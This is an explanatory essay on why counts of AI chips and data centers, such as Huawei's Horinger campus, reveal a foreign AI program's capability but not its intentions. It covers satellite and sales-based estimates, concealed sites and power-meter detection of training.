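# What compute and chip counts cannot reveal about a foreign AI program's intentions

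## Capability, intention and warning

Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, runs a data center campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in the research group's directory of AI data centers, the computing equipment there draws about 170 megawatts. The equipment's purpose is harder to establish. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, inferred from Huawei's documentation that much of the campus specializes in AI, and thought that it "likely serves a diverse set of end users and applications". Outsiders can establish little more than that. A satellite photograph cannot show whether a hall is used to answer shoppers' questions or to train a model for a security ministry.

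The study of foreign AI programs is largely an attempt to get from knowing a program's capabilities to knowing its intentions. Its working vocabulary comes from intelligence services, which had the same difficulty with tanks and missiles. Most of the public material is American and concerns China, but a Chinese analyst with good photographs of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest AI site in the world, would find it just as hard to determine the intentions behind it. Each side also suspects the other. In 2013, the political scientist Yarhi-Milo described both an American ambassador's worry about China's intentions and the view of Chinese officials that American policy was a "sophisticated ploy to frustrate China's growth".

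### What a program can do and what it will do

A program's *capability* is what it could do with the resources and skills it has. The term comes from military staff work, where it means the courses of action physically open to an enemy. Smith, in *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, a CIA paper from the early Cold War, extended it to whole nations and organizations, and insisted on separating what a nation can do from what it will do. Smith gave the example of Britain, which could have conquered Iceland and harmed American interests by doing so. Estimates left this possibility out because the conquest would have served no British aim that anyone knew of. Smith was still wary of such omissions, because few people had predicted that Tito would turn against Stalin or that the United States would give up isolationism. Smith advised analysts to reject many courses of action as improbable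 but none as impossible.

Smith also separated gross capability, which is what a country could do if nobody opposed it, from net capability, which allows for the opposition. If two rivals grow stronger in the same proportion, each one's gross capability rises but its net capability does not change. In AI, computers that can run ten thousand hacking agents at once are a gross capability, but the damage those agents would do also depends on the defenders.

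*Intention* is what the people directing a program plan to do with it, including plans that depend on events. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) describes a state's intentions as the ways it feels it will act across a wide range of future contingencies, and adds that these are usually not specific, well-developed plans. An army that has already hired a company to sort its drone footage has adopted a plan, which leaves evidence such as contracts, staff and a budget line. A government that would take over commercial data centers if war broke out also has an intention, but until then the only evidence may be a paragraph in a contingency file. Even that may not exist, since, as Jervis noted, a state may not know how it would act.

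A country can intend to act under a certain condition even if that condition never arises. The United States did not attack the Soviet missile bases in Cuba in October 1962, but *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), a textbook by an American analyst who spent three decades on strategic warning, argues that an attack was likely and that the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles because it thought so too. The book rejects some people's argument that nobody could have drawn conclusions about American intentions because no attack took place.

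An *indicator* is an observable fact that is more likely if one explanation of a program is true than if another is. Its likelihood ratio is how many times more likely it is. Grabo used "indicator" for a step that analysts expect and list in advance, and "indication" for news that someone has taken it. For example, military guards at a data center that used to sell cloud services would be an indicator of army use, and a photograph of the guards would be an indication.

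A *warning* is a judgment that a harmful development is coming, delivered early enough to act on. It is an inference that, in Grabo's words, can be "neither confirmed nor refuted until it is too late", and it has no effect until it reaches somebody who can respond. Proctor (2024) likewise ties warning to its effect of letting decision-makers prevent or soften a threat. On 15 November 1950 an American interagency committee judged that a major Chinese intervention in the Korean War was likely. Nobody ordered a halt to the advance toward the Chinese border, and the Chinese army attacked in force on 26 November. Historians and officials remember the episode as an intelligence failure, though Grabo points out that the warning existed. The opposite mistake is a *false alarm*, a warning of something that was not happening.

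### Singer's formula

Defense analysts often shorten all this to "threat equals capability times intent". Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traced the phrase to a 1958 article on disarmament by the political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote it as

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Because capability and intent multiply, the perceived threat disappears if either one falls to zero. Singer focused on capability and wanted governments to hand their weapons to the United Nations. Greenhough observes that the Cold War ended through the loss of intent instead, when the Soviet Union collapsed.

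The formula gives a misleading result when an analyst has one factor wrong. If capability and hostile intent are each scored from 0 to 10, and a program's true scores are 8 and 1, the threat is 8 out of a possible 100. An analyst who measures the capability perfectly but puts the intent at 5 arrives at 40 and may recommend an arms race. If the true intent is 5 and the analyst puts it at 1, a threat of 40 looks like 8. Mistakes about capability have the same effect, so scoring it 4 instead of 8 halves the result. Errors in the same direction also compound. If both true scores are 4 and the analyst puts both at 6, each estimate is 50 percent too high, and the product is 36 instead of 16, more than double the true value.

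The most important case for AI is when analysts know a program's capability fairly well but know very little about its intent. If threat is capability multiplied by intent, a capability between 7 and 9 and an intent between 1 and 5 put the threat between 7 and 45. Better satellite images that fix capability at exactly 8 would narrow that range only to between 8 and 40. Learning that intent is 2 or 3, with capability still between 7 and 9, would narrow it to between 14 and 27. Past a certain point, more counting reduces the uncertainty very little.

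Governments have made both errors. In the 1950s the United States considerably overestimated the Soviet missile force, an error known as the missile gap. In October 1950 President Truman and General MacArthur met on Wake Island and agreed that China was unlikely to enter the Korean War. The United States knew that Chinese troops were in Manchuria but underestimated their number. Field commanders did not prepare defenses against them because the estimated likelihood that China intended to intervene was close to zero.

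The formula is a rough tool. Intent has no unit of measurement, and the two factors are not independent, since a capability is itself evidence of what its owner wants. Grabo argued that an extraordinary military buildup is often the best single sign of intent. In the spring of 1944, the German High Command could tell from the Allied armies in Britain that an invasion was planned. That inference works because states rarely pay for an invasion force they do not expect to use. The size of a data center is weaker evidence, since a company might build an equally large one to sell cloud services. The formula also leaves out carelessness, although a laboratory that wishes nobody harm can still release a dangerous system or lose control of one.

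### Why analysts count chips

*Compute* is the computing power available for training and running AI models. It comes from specialized chips that carry out huge numbers of simple multiplications at the same time. A data center houses thousands of these chips and supplies them with electricity and cooling. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, until it performs well on a large body of examples. Running it, called inference, means using the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. One answer takes little compute, but millions of users can keep a large site busy. A site's hardware often does not show whether the site is meant for training or inference. For example, Cottier and Bye found that the servers Huawei installs at Horinger suit both.

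Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the *H100-equivalent*, named after a chip made by the American company Nvidia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, a method Epoch AI also uses. Huawei's Ascend 910C scores about 0.76 and Nvidia's newer B300 about 2.5, so 100,000 of the Huawei chips equal about 76,000 H100-equivalents, as do about 30,000 B300s. The unit measures only peak speed. Memory, the connections between chips and software quality determine how much of that speed engineers can use, so two sites with the same total may do quite different amounts of work.

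Compute became the preferred measure mostly because the other ingredients of AI are hard to see. A researcher can keep a better training method in their head, but chips are physical objects that need buildings, power lines and cooling towers. They are also scarce. They depend on a special fast memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's usable supply of it in 2026 is 73 times Huawei's. They cost enough to show up in company accounts. Chan (2026), a fellow of the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. Few firms make them. By Chan's figures, Huawei accounted for about half of the Chinese-made AI chips sold in China in 2025, and the most advanced machines for printing chips come from one Dutch company, ASML, which is not allowed to sell them to China.

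Washington also has a political reason to count chips. It can block their sale, so it wants to know how many the other side has. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, uses such numbers to argue that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

In late November 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might end up as much as nine months behind their competitors. Two months earlier, a scholar quoted in Associated Press' *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026) had called the gap "narrow and fragile". The gap in compute is far larger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as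 Nvidia. Horinger, one of the largest AI sites in China, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

Chinese models trail American ones by months despite a gap of that size in chip production, which suggests that compute is a loose guide even to capability. Part of the explanation is that China has sources of compute other than Huawei. Chan lists smuggled chips and rented computers abroad among the likely reasons Chinese laboratories have kept close, along with distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, emphasizes efficiency, meaning getting more out of each chip.

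### What the count leaves open

Even a perfect chip count that translated neatly into capability would not reveal leadership priorities, meaning what a country's leaders want from AI and what they would give up to get it. China's leaders might want artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most mental tasks, as soon as possible, or they might want useful AI in every factory. Chan thinks they want AI in factories. Other analysts may disagree, and chip counts cannot settle the question, because a country pursuing either goal would want as many chips as it could get.

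Deployment intent is how someone plans to use a system once it exists, such as whether an army plans to choose targets with a commercial laboratory's model. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, American officials and lawmakers fear Chinese uses in surveillance, cyber operations and military decision-making. All of these uses can run on the same servers as a shopping assistant.

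Chip counts also don't reveal safety practice, the care with which engineers build, test and contain their systems. A laboratory would have the same number of racks whether or not it checked that a new model wouldn't help someone make a dangerous pathogen before releasing it for anyone to download. Singer's formula leaves out safety practice too, since it is a matter of competence and caution more than hostility.

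All three questions have to be asked about a particular organization, because "a foreign program" may mean a company, a ministry or an army. Chan's testimony describes Chinese policymakers who want AI spread through the economy, companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba that talk about reaching AGI, and military and security agencies that want better means of attack and defense. Huawei owns the chips at Horinger, but other organizations may well be using them. Even a single government's intentions can be hard to identify because, as Smith wrote, nations sometimes pursue conflicting objectives at once and confuse their own citizens in the process. Americans who ask what "China" intends for a startup's model make the same mistake as a Chinese analyst who takes a speech by the head of an American laboratory for a statement of Pentagon policy.

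Evidence on these questions comes partly from technical monitoring and open-source analysis. *Technical monitoring* is collection by instruments, such as satellite images, power measurements and intercepted signals. Images and power readings help analysts assess capability but reveal little about purpose, although an intercepted conversation may reveal a great deal. *Open-source analysis*, which is unrelated to open-source software, is the study of public material, including research papers, government plans, speeches, contracts and the models that companies release. It costs little and anyone can check it, but officials know that foreigners will read their plans and speeches, and a released model shows only what its makers chose to release. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers may well have much better models in private.

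*Human contact* means learning from people, through official talks, visits, scientific exchange, defectors or spies. It includes watching for costly signals, which are acts that would harm a party's interests if its stated intention were false. Contact can reveal things that cameras don't record, such as whether a safety test took place or whether a minister believed the speech. But witnesses may lie, or their knowledge may be out of date because they left the laboratory two years ago.

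## How chips and data centers are counted from outside

Analysts count another country's AI chips in two ways. They can use production and sales records to work out who bought the chips, or use satellite photographs of data centers to work out how many chips each one could hold. Sales records can give a good national total without showing where the chips are, while photographs show the buildings but not the chips inside. The better estimates combine both kinds of evidence.

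### From the factory to the owner

Chips are traceable because only a few companies can make their parts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how governments might enforce a treaty that limits AI development. It notes that one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the main source of fast memory. An analyst who knows how much memory reached a chip designer can estimate how many chips the designer could finish.

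Epoch AI used memory this way to estimate Huawei's production in 2026. It calculated that Huawei could make 750,000 units of a new chip that uses slower, more plentiful memory, and 430,000 Ascend 910Cs with Samsung memory that it had stockpiled or smuggled. Fast memory made in China would be enough for another 240,000 chips, and newly smuggled memory for 80,000 more. That makes 1.5 million chips, or about 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI is unsure about the exact mix, but the total matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship. Engineers have also taken a 910C apart and found TSMC processors and Korean memory inside.

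Analysts next look for the buyers. Nvidia publishes its revenue and its largest customers tell investors what they spend, so analysts can divide most of a year's output among named companies. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, since ChinaTalk quotes Epoch AI's total of about 20 million in that unit. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI assigned 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mixture of small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think analysts could trace much of this remainder too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of any secret cluster, and a high one, since it is about the size of Colossus 2.

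Knowing who owns the chips doesn't establish where they are. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers accounts for only 15 percent of the world total. Company accounts can also point to the wrong country, because customers may be billed in one place and use the chips in another. Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a Chinese magazine article on the risks of renting computing power in Southeast Asia, reports that customers billed in Singapore bring in about 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue. More than 99 percent of the hardware they buy goes outside Singapore, mostly to data centers elsewhere in the region.

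### From the photograph to the chips

Commercial satellite pictures cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to identify a data center in them. The main hall is usually the largest building around and often has a pale, flat roof. A building with only trucks and loading bays along its walls is probably a warehouse. A data center has an electrical substation nearby, rows of backup generators that look like thin rectangles without fans, and cooling equipment, such as boxy chillers or clusters of cooling towers with round fan openings several feet across.

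Cooling is the most useful clue to a data center's size. Almost all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat, which the building has to remove, so its cooling capacity limits the computing power it can run. Epoch AI relied on this when it estimated the capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus in November 2026.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded one zone because it had too little cooling. They could find only three cooling towers and a few small chillers on one roof, and nothing on the next. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as ordinary servers, so those buildings are unlikely to hold many of them. Four buildings in the other zones looked complete and had dense cooling on their roofs. From the type, size and number of cooling units, Cottier and Bye calculated that the four could support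 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

A finished building may still be empty, so analysts at Epoch AI looked for signs that the equipment was running. The clearest sign is turning cooling fans. An imaging satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, and a fan blade moves in between, which leaves colored "ghosts" in the picture. The analysts also noticed water vapor above cooling towers and cars parked outside. On this evidence, they judged that one building was running by June 2025, another by May 2026 and a third by August 2026. They expect the fourth to open around 22 December, because a local government announced the completion paperwork in September and the servers probably take another three months to install.

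Analysts can't tell from moving fans how full a building is. Epoch AI assumed that equipment fills 76 percent of the racks, the rate reported for the whole Horinger district. That lowers the figure for the four buildings from 286 megawatts to about 216, including 170 for the three that are running. Those three would use about 224 megawatts if their racks were full and about 112 if they were half full.

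Estimating the number of chips from a data center's megawatts requires assuming which chips are inside, because satellites can't see them. Epoch AI assumed that Huawei installs its own. It used Huawei's estimated sales over time, allowed four months between sale and installation, and calculated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Epoch AI counted each 910C as 0.76 H100-equivalents and each 910B as less than half that. Its central estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 36,000 to 141,000.

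At 170 megawatts, Epoch AI's estimate of 81,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger works out to 2.1 kilowatts each. Koopmanschap and Barten use about 1 kilowatt per Nvidia H100. If the Horinger halls held H100s, the same electricity would run about 170,000 of them, twice Epoch AI's estimate and above the top of its range. Huawei's documents make that unlikely. At a site with an unknown tenant, though, an analyst could measure the power perfectly and still easily be wrong about the compute by a factor of two.

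Horinger will probably use even more power per unit of compute. Epoch AI expects a fifth AI building to open there in early 2028, with Ascend 950 chips that are about half as fast as an H100. With five buildings running, the campus would use 62 percent more power than with four, but have only 36 percent more compute. Someone who tracked only the cooling towers would expect compute to grow as much as power.

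Cottier and Bye also checked the result against sales records. Huawei had sold about 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have taken about 11 percent of them, which is plausible for one of the largest sites in China. The estimate is uncertain, but even with 141,000 H100-equivalents, Horinger would have only an eighth of Colossus 2's compute.

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to determine from satellite images. The Horinger case partly supports this, since the information about chip type came from documents and sales data. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images are still useful for checking construction and roughly estimating capacity. Its studies of sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates found that company announcements did not always match what was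 on the ground.

### What the methods miss

Horinger is easy to find because it is huge and nobody is hiding it. Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that satellite images reliably reveal data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. They based this on Joshua Clymer's program for identifying data centers in satellite images, which found every site above 10 megawatts in a test sample and missed all four smaller ones, which used 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

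The 10-megawatt threshold makes physical sense because a data center of that power fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers, which are unusual on a building that small. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A 1-megawatt data center can use the same chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and a 100-kilowatt one fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

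Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt figure rests on Clymer's study alone. One study can show that outsiders are able to find sites of that size, but not that smaller ones are undetectable. Intelligence agencies may do better than researchers who use public data. The amount of compute that 10 megawatts can power also depends on the chips. At Horinger's 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, it would support fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents, so a secret site using Huawei chips would have to be larger and more conspicuous than an equally capable one using Nvidia chips.

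Electricity records can help analysts find data centers, which draw nearly the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. The US government has identified 137 of them in the United States, some using as much as 500 megawatts. Foreign analysts would also need the local power company's cooperation, which they are unlikely to get.

All of this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide anything. Koopmanschap and Barten think an owner could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding the largest would be difficult. A site at the top of that range would have more compute than Horinger has today. Regular inspections could find some of these sites, but only if governments allowed them.

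*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an unusual way to hide a data center, putting it under the sea. The Chinese company Highlander already runs sealed capsules of servers on the seabed off Hainan. The study concludes that a government could train a large model underwater with 100,000 H100-equivalents, though at great cost. Seawater makes cooling easy, and existing undersea cables can carry far more than the 150 to 200 megawatts needed.

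The main obstacle is maintenance. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A cluster six times larger would stop about every half hour if failures grew in proportion. Technicians can't enter a steel capsule on the seabed to reconnect a cable, so the operator would need many spare chips and connections.

Underwater data center capsules would be hard to find once they were running. In most coastal waters, currents would disperse their heat before it showed at the surface. A listening device would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometers to pick up the hum of their transformers, which would often put it inside the other country's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms also hum at the same frequencies. Construction would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay undersea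 cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables required, and most carry transponders that show their position. Teague and colleagues think a government hiding a data center would more likely put it in a mine or an ordinary-looking factory. Those sites might be easier to detect once they were running, but their construction would attract less attention.

### How much compute China has

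ChinaTalk estimated China's compute by adding up four sources. Legal purchases from abroad, the easiest to count because the sellers are public companies, come to about 460,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly half of that comes from the H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although ChinaTalk says the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running finished models.

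Chinese companies had made chips equivalent to about 904,000 H100s, with about 700,000 of that total coming from Huawei. Much of the uncertainty in this estimate comes from doubts about how fast the chips really are. The estimate is also quickly becoming outdated, because Huawei's expected production in 2026 would nearly double it.

Smuggled chips leave no sales records, so analysts have to infer the total from the cases that come to light. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses evidence from both ends of the trade. At the export end, Epoch AI collected indictments and news reports of missing chips, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. American prosecutors have accused employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. Journalists reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000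 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown that the other 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows that none did.

Epoch AI then had to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. It assumed that investigators and reporters catch between 10 and 80 percent, most likely about a quarter, and that some accusations are false or exaggerated. This gave a total of about 530,000. It also multiplied the estimated number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells, which gave about 700,000. Its combined estimate was 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk estimates 452,000, but a single news story can change its figures substantially. Its estimate of smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public.

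Rented compute is the hardest to count. American law bars Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips but mostly lets them rent the same chips in other countries. Some contracts are public. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a $1.2 billion deal that gives Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s through a Japanese provider. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, these chips provide nearly half as much compute as Horinger.

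*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that China rents between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. For the upper limit, King started with the roughly 20 million sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, then subtracted sales to China, chips owned by companies that don't rent them out, and chips that serve American AI laboratories. The lower limit is the sum of the Chinese rentals that journalists had reported, and King thinks the true number is probably close to it. ChinaTalk estimated about 1 million, including an allowance for undiscovered deals.

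The table gives ChinaTalk's estimates in H100-equivalents, next to newer figures where other analysts have produced them.

| Source of compute | ChinaTalk's estimate | Range | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Epoch AI: Huawei to add 880,000 in 2026 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Epoch AI: 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
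| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | King: 670,000 to 9 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

A total of 2.8 million would be about an eighth of the world's AI compute. A different writer at ChinaTalk instead estimated how much compute China needs to train its models and serve its users, and also got about 2.8 million. The two didn't compare results until they had finished. The agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, since the second writer called the method less precise and said both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

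It is debatable whether chips rented abroad should count as much as chips at home. ChinaTalk thought the distance would make them unsuitable for large training runs, but people in the industry told Caijing that many Chinese companies train their models abroad and run them at home. Rented compute is easier to lose. Nvidia's partners now face a 51 percent non-Chinese quota on overseas rentals, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

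National power statistics are even less help. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) counted more than 24 gigawatts of capacity in over a thousand Chinese data centers in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, and found that earlier published estimates differed by a factor of 15. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells this data. At Horinger's rate, 24 gigawatts would run about 11 million H100-equivalents, roughly four times ChinaTalk's total, so most of those data centers must be used for ordinary computing or be partly empty.

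A Chinese analyst counting American chips would have an easier job, because the largest American buyers publish their accounts every quarter. The biggest tenant of Chinese data centers, by contrast, doesn't file an American-style annual report, and several of the largest landlords have never been listed on a stock exchange, according to Everlyn and colleagues.

### The missile gap

American intelligence agencies had a worse counting problem during the missile gap of the late 1950s. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. A year later, the agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial ability to have 100 such missiles in service in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962, but in 1961 it had about four.

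The forecast described what Soviet factories could build, and nobody had good evidence of what they were actually building. American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding the expected launch sites, but they had covered too little of the country to show that there were none. The flights ended in May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down a U-2.

In August 1960, the United States recovered the first film from Corona, its new photographic satellite. That one mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. Early Soviet missiles were also hard to hide, since they needed enormous launch pads and railway lines, but in June 1961 U.S. intelligence agencies still believed the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers. More satellite film arrived over the summer. Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who had been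 meeting British and American officers since April, also told them that the missile force was much smaller than Soviet leaders claimed. In September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

Better sensors should also improve chip counts. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite, takes heat images day and night at a resolution of 3.5 meters, which should make it easier to tell which data centers on land are running. Satellites can't show who rents the data centers, but cloud companies' records can. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers how much of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

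## Why a chip count does not identify a purpose

Suppose every analyst accepted ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China. They could still disagree about whether China is running a crash program, meaning a state-directed rush to build AGI before anyone else, or whether its companies are simply growing to meet demand. The argument that the total can't settle this has three steps:

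1. Programs with different aims buy the same hardware.
2. Outsiders mostly can't see what the owners do with it.
3. A given count is therefore almost as likely under one aim as under another, so learning it should barely change anyone's opinion.

The conclusion follows if the claims about hardware and visibility are true. Both are mostly true, and the exceptions are the cases where hardware is good evidence of a purpose.

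### The same chips for different aims

DeepSeek, the Chinese AI laboratory, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used machine learning to trade stocks. High-Flyer made DeepSeek a separate company in May 2023, and according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates*, the two still often share staff and computers. A count of High-Flyer's chips in spring 2023 would have been equally consistent with a trading firm and an AGI laboratory.

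American companies are no easier to tell apart by chip count. Meta earns its money from advertising, and OpenAI exists to build AGI. Each was due to have a site of about a million H100-equivalents by November 2026, according to Epoch AI.

The type of chip can reveal more than the number. Nvidia's H20 is better suited to running models than to training them, so an owner with many H20s probably plans to serve users. But Chinese companies bought H20s largely because American law allowed Nvidia to sell them, so the purchases reflect American rules more than Chinese plans. A laboratory trying to build AGI would also need many chips for work other than its main training runs. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei points out that DeepSeek and its American rivals own many more chips than they used to train their best-known models, and use the rest for research.

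### What happens inside the halls

Outsiders may be able to learn something about how an owner uses a site, because training leaves a physical trace. When thousands of chips train a model together, they all compute for a fraction of a second, then all exchange results, which takes less power. The site's power draw therefore rises and falls about once a second. A site that answers users' questions doesn't show this pattern, because requests arrive at random moments.

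*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding this beat. In its scenario, an operator has promised to run only inference, and an inspector clamps a power meter onto the site's supply cable. The beat is hard to detect because it drifts. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheated chip slows the whole run. A simple test for a fixed frequency caught 98 percent of simulated training runs when the beat was steady, but only 23 percent when it wandered by about 0.4 cycles per second.

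The method therefore follows the beat as it moves. It cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping pieces of 16 seconds and measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency in each piece. It then searches for the path through the pieces that stays on strong frequencies without jumping far between one piece and the next. Submarine hunters and physicists looking for gravitational waves use the same technique, called Viterbi tracking. In simplified form, each path gets a score:

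Score = (total strength along the path − total size of the jumps) ÷ number of pieces

The inspector concludes the site is training if the best path scores above a threshold that only 1 percent of inference recordings reach. At that threshold, the method detected between 96 and 100 percent of training runs, depending on how much the beat drifted. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, because with only one the method detected just a third of the runs.

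All these recordings came from a computer simulation. Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training power from earlier research based on published measurements, but they wrote the inference model themselves and have not checked it against a real site.

Of eight tested ways to disguise training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step hid much. Its most effective form concealed training in 73 percent of five-minute recordings, though an inspector who watched for a whole day still caught 87 percent of the runs. In experiments on a tiny model, this disguise required roughly two to four times as much compute for the same result, but the increase for a large model is uncertain. An operator could also install batteries to smooth out the power demand, and the inspector would then have to move the meter closer to the chips.

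The method needs a tamper-proof meter on the site, and the inspector must own the meter. Without an agreement, American analysts can't install one at Horinger, and Chinese analysts can't install one at Colossus 2. Such meters could be useful under a treaty that limited training. Even then, some ordinary work, such as running a model over a huge batch of documents, can produce a rhythm in the readings similar to that of training. A meter also can't show what a model is for or who is training it.

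Analysts can easily misidentify who is using a data center, because the owner is often a different company. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, in Memphis, and Anthropic as its user. Oracle owns the campus in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses. A Chinese analyst who studied Elon Musk's speeches to learn the purpose of Colossus 1 would be studying the wrong company. Epoch AI names no user for a site at Nusajaya, Malaysia, that has more than three times Horinger's compute.

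### How far a count moves an estimate

An observation's likelihood ratio is its probability if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is. A ratio of 1 means that the observation is useless for choosing between them. To update an estimate, an analyst multiplies the odds by the ratio:

New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a country is running a crash AGI program and a 90 percent chance that its AI industry is growing commercially, which gives odds of 1 to 9. A new count then finds more chips than expected. The analyst thinks this result had an 80 percent chance under a crash program and a 60 percent chance under commercial growth, so the odds of a crash program are multiplied by 80 ÷ 60, or about 1.33. The odds become 1.33 to 9, and the estimate rises from 10 percent to about 13 percent.

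The probabilities are invented, but 0.6 is a plausible figure for commercial growth. The record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, in a country where companies do most of the building, so commercial growth often exceeds expectations. Using 0.4 instead would give a ratio of 2 and about an 18 percent chance of a crash program. The ratio would have to be 9 for that chance to reach 50 percent.

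The strength of power meter evidence depends on the question. The method catches at least 96 percent of training runs and raises a false alarm 1 percent of the time, so a detection is at least 96 times as likely from a site that is training models as from one that is only running finished models. That makes it excellent evidence of training but very weak evidence of a crash program, since ordinary AI companies train models too.

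### Chips and results

DeepSeek's rise illustrates how loosely chips predict capability. In 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, it told senior American officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek matched it five months later. Katrina Mulligan, an OpenAI executive who works with the government, told a conference that the company had not expected the first lab to catch up to be Chinese, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*.

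Investors were reacting mainly to the cost. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down for China, and used 2.79 million chip-hours, which the report priced at $5.6 million. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares this with a Llama model from Meta that performed no better and took 30.84 million hours on faster chips, eleven times as many. DeepSeek saved compute by activating only part of the model for each piece of text, calculating with less precise numbers, and compressing what the model keeps in memory as it writes. Someone who estimated the model's abilities from its chip-hours, assuming Meta's efficiency, would have expected a much weaker model.

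Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thought people were drawing the wrong lesson from DeepSeek's model, which he considered roughly on trend. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and that the model was close to American ones seven to ten months older. The 2,048 chips were also only those used in the final training run. SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of that generation, and Amodei guessed that major American laboratories had two to three times as many. Allen, an analyst who testified to the House science committee, also argued that leading AI still needs huge numbers of chips. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and supports the export controls, but the larger fleet does explain much of the surprise.

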